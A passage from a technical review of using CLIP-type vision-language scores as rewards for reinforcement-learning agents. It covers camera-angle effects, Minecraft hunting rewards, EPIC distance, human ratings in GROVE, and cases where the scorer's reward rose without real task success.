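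The closest evidence comes from a search over poses by Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024) in *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*. They generated 2.5 million positions of a MuJoCo humanoid with a small blue cube. For each of 256 sentences, they picked the position that a large EVA-CLIP model scored highest when viewed from the front. EVA-CLIP models are trained in much the same way as CLIP.

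Some of the winning poses looked right only in the front view. For "downward-facing dog yoga pose", the right leg was behind the body. For "holding a blue box", the humanoid and the cube seemed close together but were far apart. For "boxing guard", the body looked convincing from the front but was visibly off balance from the side.

The researchers then picked poses by their average score from three cameras, one at the front and one 45 degrees to each side. The table gives the average scores of both sets. Neither set was chosen using the camera at 22.5 degrees.

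| Camera that scores the pose | Picked from the front only | Picked from three views |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.626 | 0.615 |
| 22.5° to the left | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| 45° to the left | 0.584 | 0.610 |
| 45° to the right | 0.579 | 0.612 |

Selecting the highest of 2.5 million noisy scores favors poses that scored well partly by luck, so part of the drop from front to side would occur even without hidden limbs. Four other CLIP-type models, none of them used in the selection, provide a partial check. They scored the two sets of poses almost equally from the front, but all four gave higher side-view scores to the poses picked from three views. The weakness in the side views is therefore not just an artifact of the model used to pick the poses.

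A search can return a pose that no agent could reach or hold. A figure in an off-balance boxing guard would fall over once the physics engine started running, so reinforcement learning might not find the same poses. Cachet and colleagues also trained agents on image-text scores, but they always used three views, so their results don't show what a single view would have encouraged. They report no success rate judged by people or by the simulator.

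Some evidence also supports the incentive to turn toward the camera. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind TADPoLe, scored videos of simulated humanoids with ViCLIP. It found that frontal views often scored higher because more of the body was visible, regardless of how well the humanoid moved. It doesn't report an agent that turned around to get a higher score. For a sentence like "a humanoid robot kneeling", turning would do no harm, since a robot that kneels facing the camera is still kneeling.

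The body can leave the frame if the camera is fixed, like the one Rocamonde and colleagues used, but an empty frame should match a sentence about a robot poorly. In the pose search, the camera followed the body, so the body could not leave the frame.

### When the agent carries the camera

Minecraft is played in first person, so the agent also controls the camera. In *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Lu (2024) trained agents to hunt animals using MineCLIP, the video-text scorer from *MineDojo*. The agents tended to stare at their target instead of approaching it. In one example, the score did not rise steadily as the player walked up to a cow.

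Since the main sign of distance in a picture is apparent size, Jiang and Lu built a reward from it. They adapted MineCLIP to mark which patches of the image contained the target, which gives a map m, and multiplied the map by a bell-shaped weight k that is largest at the center of the view:

$$r = \text{mean}(m \circ k)$$

The symbol ∘ means multiplying the two grids patch by patch. Halving the distance to an animal makes it cover about four times as much of the image, so walking toward it raises the reward.

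| Task | MineCLIP score | Target-size reward | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 3.8% | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 5.3% | 68.8% | 2.5% |
| Hunt a pig | 2.3% | 58.3% | 0.5% |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0% | 29.5% | 0.5% |

The agents trained with MineCLIP hunted about as badly as those trained on the task reward alone, so the score mostly failed to help rather than making them worse.

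When two cows were present, removing the central weighting from the target-size reward cut success from 67.0% to 14.5%. Jiang and Lu suggest that without this weighting, the agent can earn a high reward by keeping both animals in view, which discourages it from approaching either one.

The MineCLIP score has been described as uncorrelated with distance, but another measurement suggests that this is too strong. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) compared scores with the apparent size of a cow over 5,000 steps. The correlation was 0.62 for the original MineCLIP, 0.66 for a retrained copy, and 0.81 for a new scorer trained to be more sensitive to size. Both findings can be true if MineCLIP mainly responds to whether a cow is visible. The score would then correlate fairly well with size over a long recording but give little guidance once the cow is in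 view.

### What several views can and cannot fix

If a second camera is at an angle θ to the first, a gap of length d along the first camera's line of sight appears in the second view as a sideways gap of about d sin θ. A 0.2 m gap appears as 0.2 m at a right angle and 0.14 m at 45 degrees. Two well-separated views are therefore enough to locate a gripper and a target if both objects are visible in both views and the scorer responds to small gaps.

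*MVR* compares camera angles most directly, although its agents received a task reward as well as the ViCLIP score. The cameras were a quarter turn apart, and the program picked one at random for each episode it filmed. The scores then trained a network that receives the simulator state but no information about the camera. The network's average outputs for two clips are converted into a probability that one is better, with the same formula as in *RL-VLM-F*. Training matches this probability to the one that the two ViCLIP scores give. A bonus that one camera gives to every behavior should average out over many pairs, because the choice of camera doesn't depend on the behavior.

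The table shows average returns over three runs, out of a maximum of 1,000. The cameras at 90° and 270° are the side views.

| Task | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 914 | 929 | 912 | 931 | 919 |
| Run | 611 | 651 | 875 | 568 | 749 |
| Cross slopes | 560 | 639 | 647 | 658 | 735 |
| Sit on a movable chair | 528 | 659 | 452 | 724 | 757 |

Among single cameras, the side views did best for sitting, which Luo, Zhang and colleagues attribute to the distance between robot and chair being easier to see from the side. They report that going from one view to four raised returns for the last three tasks by 96 to 98 points, which matches a comparison with the 90° camera. Compared with the best single camera for each task, four views scored 77 points higher on slopes and 33 higher on the chair, but 126 lower at running. Most of these differences are no larger than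 the variation between runs. Using four views is still practical because nobody has to know the best angle in advance.

Extra cameras can also add noise. Zhou and colleagues plotted CLIP-type embeddings of five Meta-World tasks seen from three angles, and the images clustered by camera angle instead of by task. If the program picks one camera per episode, the reward changes with the camera as well as with the behavior. Scoring every state from every camera avoids this because every score then includes each camera's effect. This takes more computation, but Cachet and colleagues reduced it by training a small network to predict the three-view embedding from the body's position, which is about 40,000 times faster than rendering and encoding the images.

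Zhou and colleagues instead retrained the image encoder. They split each embedding into a scene part and a camera part, combined the scene part of one image with the camera part of another, and trained the model to reconstruct the first image's scene from the second image's angle. After training, the scene embeddings clustered by task.

Adding cameras doesn't fix every fault. A gripper can close around a small object and hide it from every side. *Reward-Zero* reports noisier CLIP scores when objects are small or partly hidden, and suggests an encoder that works with finer image detail. This could help with small objects but not with fully hidden ones. Averaging scores across cameras also lets a high score from one view offset a low score from another, so a pose that looks wrong from the side can still get the highest average if its front view scores well enough.

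Still images don't show how fast an agent is moving, even from several camera angles. In the *MVR* experiments, agents trained on the task reward alone scored 648 points at running, while agents that also received a reward fitted to CLIP's scores for single images scored 15.

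## Whether a higher CLIP score means the task was done

A researcher can check a CLIP reward before training by labeling a fixed set of frames as successes or failures and comparing the labels with the scores. After training, the researcher can check whether agents with high CLIP reward also have high ground-truth success. A reward can pass the first check and fail the second because training changes which frames the agent produces.

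### EPIC distance for a goal task

For the first check, Rocamonde and colleagues used EPIC distance, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. In general, the method first adjusts both rewards so that potential-based shaping makes no difference, and then correlates them. When a reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, the adjustment just subtracts a constant, which doesn't affect a correlation. For a goal task this leaves

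$$D = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the CLIP score and a label that is 1 for a goal frame and 0 for any other. The distance is 0 for perfect agreement, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect disagreement. Because the label has only two values, the correlation simplifies to

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_{\text{label}}}{\sigma_{\text{score}}}\left(\text{mean score of goal frames} - \text{mean score of other frames}\right)$$

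where σ is a standard deviation. EPIC distance therefore depends on how far apart the two averages are, relative to how much the scores vary overall.

It also depends on which frames are in the set. For kneeling, Rocamonde and colleagues took the run with the highest reward under their largest CLIP model, recorded episodes from that run's saved policies, and had one author label every image.

### Four sizes of CLIP

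The researchers repeated the kneeling experiment with four CLIP models, from the original RN50 up to ViT-bigG-14, the largest publicly available. EPIC distance to the human labels fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. But agents trained with rewards from the three smaller models succeeded at kneeling in 0% of episodes, while those trained with rewards from the largest succeeded in 100%.

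The success criterion could explain part of this jump, since an agent that kneels for 40% of an episode counts as a complete failure. But the raw labels also differ starkly between the two largest models, so the criterion can't be the whole explanation.

The choice of frames may matter more. They all came from a run trained with rewards from the largest model, so the set probably leaves out postures the other agents settled into. If ViT-H-14, the second-largest model, scored an odd crouch higher than kneeling, its agent would learn to crouch. But if the agent trained with the largest model never crouched that way, the crouch wouldn't be in the set and couldn't raise ViT-H-14's distance.

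Rocamonde and colleagues conclude that CLIP rewards are remarkably robust once the model is large enough. The scaling test supports this for one posture, with two training runs per model. Training with the same largest model failed to produce crossed arms, so a model that is large enough for one task description may not be large enough for another.

### Good average agreement with a bad best frame

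Suppose a set holds 500 goal frames that score 0.30, 490 failures that score 0.20 and 10 failures that score 0.32. The ten best-scoring frames are all failures, even though the correlation between score and success (about 0.97) and the EPIC distance (about 0.12) look excellent. An agent that can hold one of those failure poses for 100 steps gets a total reward of 32, compared with 30 for holding the correct pose.

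Training then makes the bad pose common. If the trained agent's episodes consist of 900 frames of the bad pose, 50 goal frames and 50 ordinary failures, the scorer, which has not changed, has a correlation of −0.11 and a distance of 0.75.

A much larger distance can be harmless. The third row of the table shows a different invented scorer, which scores 500 goal frames at 0.21, 250 failures at 0.20 and another 250 failures at 0.10.

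| Scorer and frames | ρ | EPIC distance | Best-scoring frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scorer, before training | 0.97 | 0.12 | Failure |
| First scorer, after training | −0.11 | 0.75 | Failure |
| Second scorer | 0.65 | 0.42 | Success |

The best policy under a CLIP reward depends on the highest-scoring frames that the agent can reach and hold, and these may be too rare to affect an average. Rocamonde and colleagues write in their appendix that the quality of this policy depends entirely on ρ, but the first and third rows show that this isn't true in general. With the second scorer, the margin of 0.01 between success and the nearest failure may be too small for the agent to learn from.

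Sorting the frames by score and labeling the top hundred would be a more useful check. It would still miss any pose that no agent has reached yet, so it would need repeating as training goes on.

### CLIP scores and human ratings in GROVE

Few studies report both a trained agent's CLIP score and an independent judgment of what it did. One that does uses an earlier system, *AnySkill*, as its CLIP-only baseline. To build it, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind the kitchen experiments, trained a controller to imitate 93 recordings of human movement, such as walking, dancing and kicking. A second policy then chose among the learned movements six times a second. Its reward was the CLIP score plus a bonus for staying close to the recorded movements. This design makes contorted bodies less likely, so when an agent fails, it will often move plausibly but do the wrong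 thing.

*GROVE* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar controller and added two components. The first is a reward function based on the positions and speeds of the joints, which a language model writes as code. If the CLIP score falls for eight steps in a row and ends below 0.1, the language model writes new code. The second, Pose2CLIP, is a small network that predicts CLIP's image embedding directly from the body's joint angles. The researchers trained it on 1.7 million frames of poses, rendered with realistic textures and lighting from five angles, and averaged the five embeddings. Pose2CLIP therefore avoids the simulator's crude graphics and the dependence on a single camera.

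Thirty people rated how well each motion carried out its instruction, on a scale from 0 to 10. The five instructions included "conduct the orchestra" and "position body in a shape of 'C'". The CLIP scores below are cosine similarities, apparently multiplied by 100.

| Reward used in training | CLIP score | Rated completion |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP on simulator images (AnySkill) | 23.9 | 6.11 |
| Language model's code, never rewritten | 23.0 | 6.62 |
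| Language model's code, with rewriting | 24.1 | 6.65 |
| CLIP on simulator images and code | 24.1 | 6.95 |
| Pose2CLIP alone | 24.5 | 6.79 |
| Pose2CLIP and code, never rewritten | 25.3 | 7.27 |
| Pose2CLIP and code, with rewriting | 29.0 | 7.92 |

CLIP score and completion rating rank the first two rows in opposite orders. Training on CLIP gave a higher CLIP score than training on the language model's code (23.9 against 23.0), but a lower completion rating (6.1 against 6.6). This reversal is modest evidence, because the ratings differ by half a point out of ten and the table gives no margins of error. Across all seven versions, CLIP score and completion correlate at about 0.87, or 0.61 without the last row. The score tracks large differences between agents fairly well but small ones poorly.

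The CLIP-only agent doesn't look like a case of reward hacking, which should produce an unusually high CLIP score alongside poor completion. Five of the other six versions scored higher than this agent on the measure it was trained to maximize, so it evidently failed to find motions with higher CLIP scores. The paper's training curves for three instructions, including one about folding the arms over the chest, fit this explanation, since the CLIP-based reward converged faster when the agent also learned from the code. However, the CLIP-only agent trained on plain simulator images, so if the researchers computed the final scores from better renderings, it was maximizing a somewhat different number.

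For "running while jumping hurdles", the agent trained on CLIP alone ran but barely left the ground. The agent trained on the language model's code alone did the same, so the missing jump isn't specific to CLIP. Agents trained with Pose2CLIP clearly jumped, even without the code. Pose2CLIP also scores one pose at a time, so scoring single frames can't by itself explain the missing jump. The more realistic renderings behind Pose2CLIP, or the averaging over five angles, may have made an airborne body easier to recognize.

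Cui and colleagues also tested VLM-RM itself, without the motion controller, on a humanoid that had to bow at a right angle. Raters gave it 1.7 out of 10 with the original textures and 3.5 with improved ones. The GROVE agent got 6.3 with the original textures, after 47 minutes of training compared with 411 for VLM-RM. The gain from better textures matches the kneeling results. The comparison with GROVE is weaker evidence about CLIP, because GROVE's reward included code that can measure the torso's angle. The bowing results include no CLIP scores, so they don't show whether the failed bows got high ones.

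The earlier AnySkill study contains a similar mismatch. Its motions had an average CLIP score of 24.18, and 24 raters gave them an average success rating of 6.16. For tasks that involved an object, such as kicking a ball, the CLIP score was slightly higher, at 24.49, but the success rating fell to 5.42. This comparison is weaker than the one in GROVE because the averages cover different text instructions, and some instructions match any picture of a humanoid better than others do. Cui and colleagues also found that an agent told to "walk in a circle" might not finish, because the image-based reward gave it too little information about direction.

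### A thresholded score that tracked real success

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* reports a better result with unmodified CLIP models. It doesn't use the raw score. It compares the goal sentence with a set of other sentences, each describing another task in the same environment. If sᵢ is the image's similarity to sentence i, the goal's share is

$$p = \frac{e^{s_{\text{goal}}/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}}$$

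where the sum includes the goal and τ controls how sharply the formula favors the best match. The agent gets a reward of 1 if p exceeds a threshold β and 0 otherwise. The episode ends as soon as it gets that reward.

If nine other sentences all score 0.24, with τ = 0.01 and β = 0.5 (again invented numbers), a frame that scores 0.26 for the goal has p = 0.45 and gets no reward, while one that scores 0.28 has p = 0.86 and gets the full reward. If a change in lighting raises all ten similarities by 0.03, p stays the same. The formula therefore cancels out anything in the picture that matches every sentence equally well, such as the presence of a robot.

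Ending the episode also removes the agent's reason to stay in a high-scoring position, because the agent gets only one reward, and discounting makes that reward worth more the earlier it comes.

The researchers tested this reward in two environments. In Playhouse, a simulated home seen from a first-person view, agents had to find objects, lift them, or place them near other objects. In AndroidEnv, they had to open apps on a simulated phone. During training, the true return rose along with the scorer reward. A steady gap remained between them, but within the training budget the true return never fell while the scorer reward kept rising. Increasing the CLIP model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the reward more accurate on recorded Playhouse episodes and also produced better agents.

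Some of the gap presumably comes from false positives, where a frame crosses the threshold before the task is done. The rest may come from the choice of goals rather than from the scorer. The researchers measured scorer reward on the training goals and true return on held-out goals, so an agent that had learned its training goals perfectly could still do worse on the new ones.

The result shows that optimizing a CLIP-based reward doesn't always lead to degenerate behavior. It may not carry over to postures, because crossed arms look much more like hanging arms than one phone app looks like another. A threshold can't separate two poses that CLIP scores almost equally, and the agent gets the full reward for any near-miss pose that scores above it. For crossed arms, the other sentences could include "a humanoid robot standing with its arms at its sides", which would at least make the comparison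 about the arms. No study in this area seems to have tried this on a humanoid.

### Plotting both curves

The score can also rise without any increase in task success. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a Meta-World arm to pick up a nut and place it onto a peg. The reward came from Qwen3-VL, a generative vision-language model that predicted whether the task was complete from the episode's frames so far. The researchers recorded this prediction and the result of the simulator's own success test at every step. Over five runs, the predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task.

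A rising scorer reward with no real success doesn't prove reward hacking on its own, since an agent partway to its first success can produce the same curves. In this case, though, the reward favored clips of the unfinished task over clips of the finished one before the arm had learned anything. The researchers cut three successful demonstrations into clips of increasing length and ran the model on each one. It rewarded 5.3% of the clips in which the nut wasn't yet on the peg, often while the arm was still picking it up, but only 0.6% of the clips in which the nut was on the peg.

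Their method, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before training starts. Another vision-language model looks at examples of the scorer's mistakes and proposes new wording, which the program keeps if it raises

$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips accepted}$$

A false reward therefore counts a hundred times as much as a missed success. For a task in which the arm puts a can into a container, the rewritten instruction reduced false rewards from 26.1% of unfinished clips to zero, and correct rewards from 100% of finished clips to 68.8%. Agents trained with the rewritten instruction did much better at the task.

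EPIC distance could have favored the original instruction. If half the clips showed a finished task, these rates would give a distance of 0.34 before the rewrite and 0.37 after it. If only a third did, the rewritten instruction would have the lower distance. The measure doesn't distinguish false rewards from missed successes, but a missed success slows the agent's learning, while a repeatable false reward can teach it a behavior other than the task.

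The model saw five frames per clip, so this isn't a failure of single-frame scoring. It isn't evidence about CLIP either, but the plot is useful for CLIP experiments. Someone training on a CLIP reward in Meta-World could make the same plot with almost no extra work, because the simulator already computes success at every step.

### Choosing a policy by its scorer reward

For each posture, Rocamonde and colleagues had a person rate only the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. This is reasonable if the reward is sound, but it is a poor test of the reward. If a policy had learned a pose that CLIP scores too highly, it would probably be the one selected.

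Choosing a policy by its true success causes the opposite problem, because someone with only CLIP scores couldn't have known which policy to choose. The chosen policy may look good, but it shows what training reached at some point, not what the CLIP reward can achieve on its own.

One solution is to decide in advance which copies of the policy to rate, for example ten evenly spaced ones from each run. At ten episodes per copy, this takes 100 viewings per run, the same number the original study used for each task. The success estimate for each copy would be less precise, but the ratings would show whether success rose or fell as the CLIP reward increased.

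### Episodes that reveal the answer

An agent can also learn the task from the way episodes end, as with the usual CartPole rule that ends an episode when the pole falls. Whether it learns to balance the pole depends on the sign of the score. If every frame scores 0.25, an agent that drops the pole after 20 steps gets a total of 5 and one that balances it for 200 steps gets 50, so the agent learns to balance. Subtracting 0.5 from every score doesn't change how the scorer ranks the frames, but it changes the totals to −5 and −50, so the agent learns to drop the pole as fast as it can.

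In MountainCar, the usual ending instead discourages success. The episode stops when the car reaches the flag, so an agent with a positive score at every step would get a higher return by staying away. Rocamonde and colleagues also removed this ending, and made the flag a state that the car can't leave, so that nothing it did afterwards could affect its return. Gumbsch and colleagues turned off early endings in their simulated experiments so that these wouldn't reveal task success.

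Some rules for ending an episode early give the agent only partial information about whether the task was done. AnySkill resets the body whenever its head drops below 15 cm, which discourages lying on the floor regardless of the instruction. It also resets the body with 80% probability after the CLIP score decreases eight times in a row. This second rule uses no information about real success, but it changes what the agent learns from. Without early endings, the average success rating fell from 6.16 to 5.05, so part of AnySkill's success comes from the resets.

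A simple control is to train one agent on a constant reward in the same environment. If that agent learns the task, a CLIP-trained agent's success there is weak evidence that the CLIP reward works.

### Reported scores and reported success

The table lists the main cases, with agents trained on CLIP itself first, then those trained on related models, then those trained on generative models. Only three of the twelve rows have both a scorer reward and a measure of true success.

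| Environment and task | Scorer | Learned behavior | Scorer reward | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo humanoid, kneeling | CLIP | Knelt | Not reported | 100% |
| MuJoCo humanoid, arms crossed | CLIP | Crossed its arms only briefly | Not reported | 0% |
| Control Suite dog, standing | CLIP | Not reported | Not reported | 4 of 25 people accepted it |
| Humanoid, bowing | CLIP | Not reported | Not reported | 1.7 or 3.5 out of 10, depending on textures |
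| Humanoid with motion controller, five instructions | CLIP | Barely jumped in the hurdle run | 23.9 | 6.1 out of 10 |
| Minigrid, reaching a square | CLIP | Wandered | Not reported | 0% |
| Playhouse and AndroidEnv | CLIP with a threshold | No reward hacking observed | Rose | Rose, with a steady gap |
| Meta-World, opening a door | LIV | Gripper went to its final position without touching the handle | Not reported | 0% |
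| Control Suite dog, walking | ViCLIP | Held one pose | Not reported | 15, against 280 when trained on the true reward |
| Walker, walking | SigLIP | Not reported | Not reported | 0.14, where an expert scores 1 |
| FetchReach, reaching a target | Gemma-3 (generative) | Gripper lined up with the target as seen from the camera | Not reported | 7% |
| Meta-World, nut onto peg | Qwen3-VL (generative) | Collected rewards before finishing | Rose | Never succeeded |
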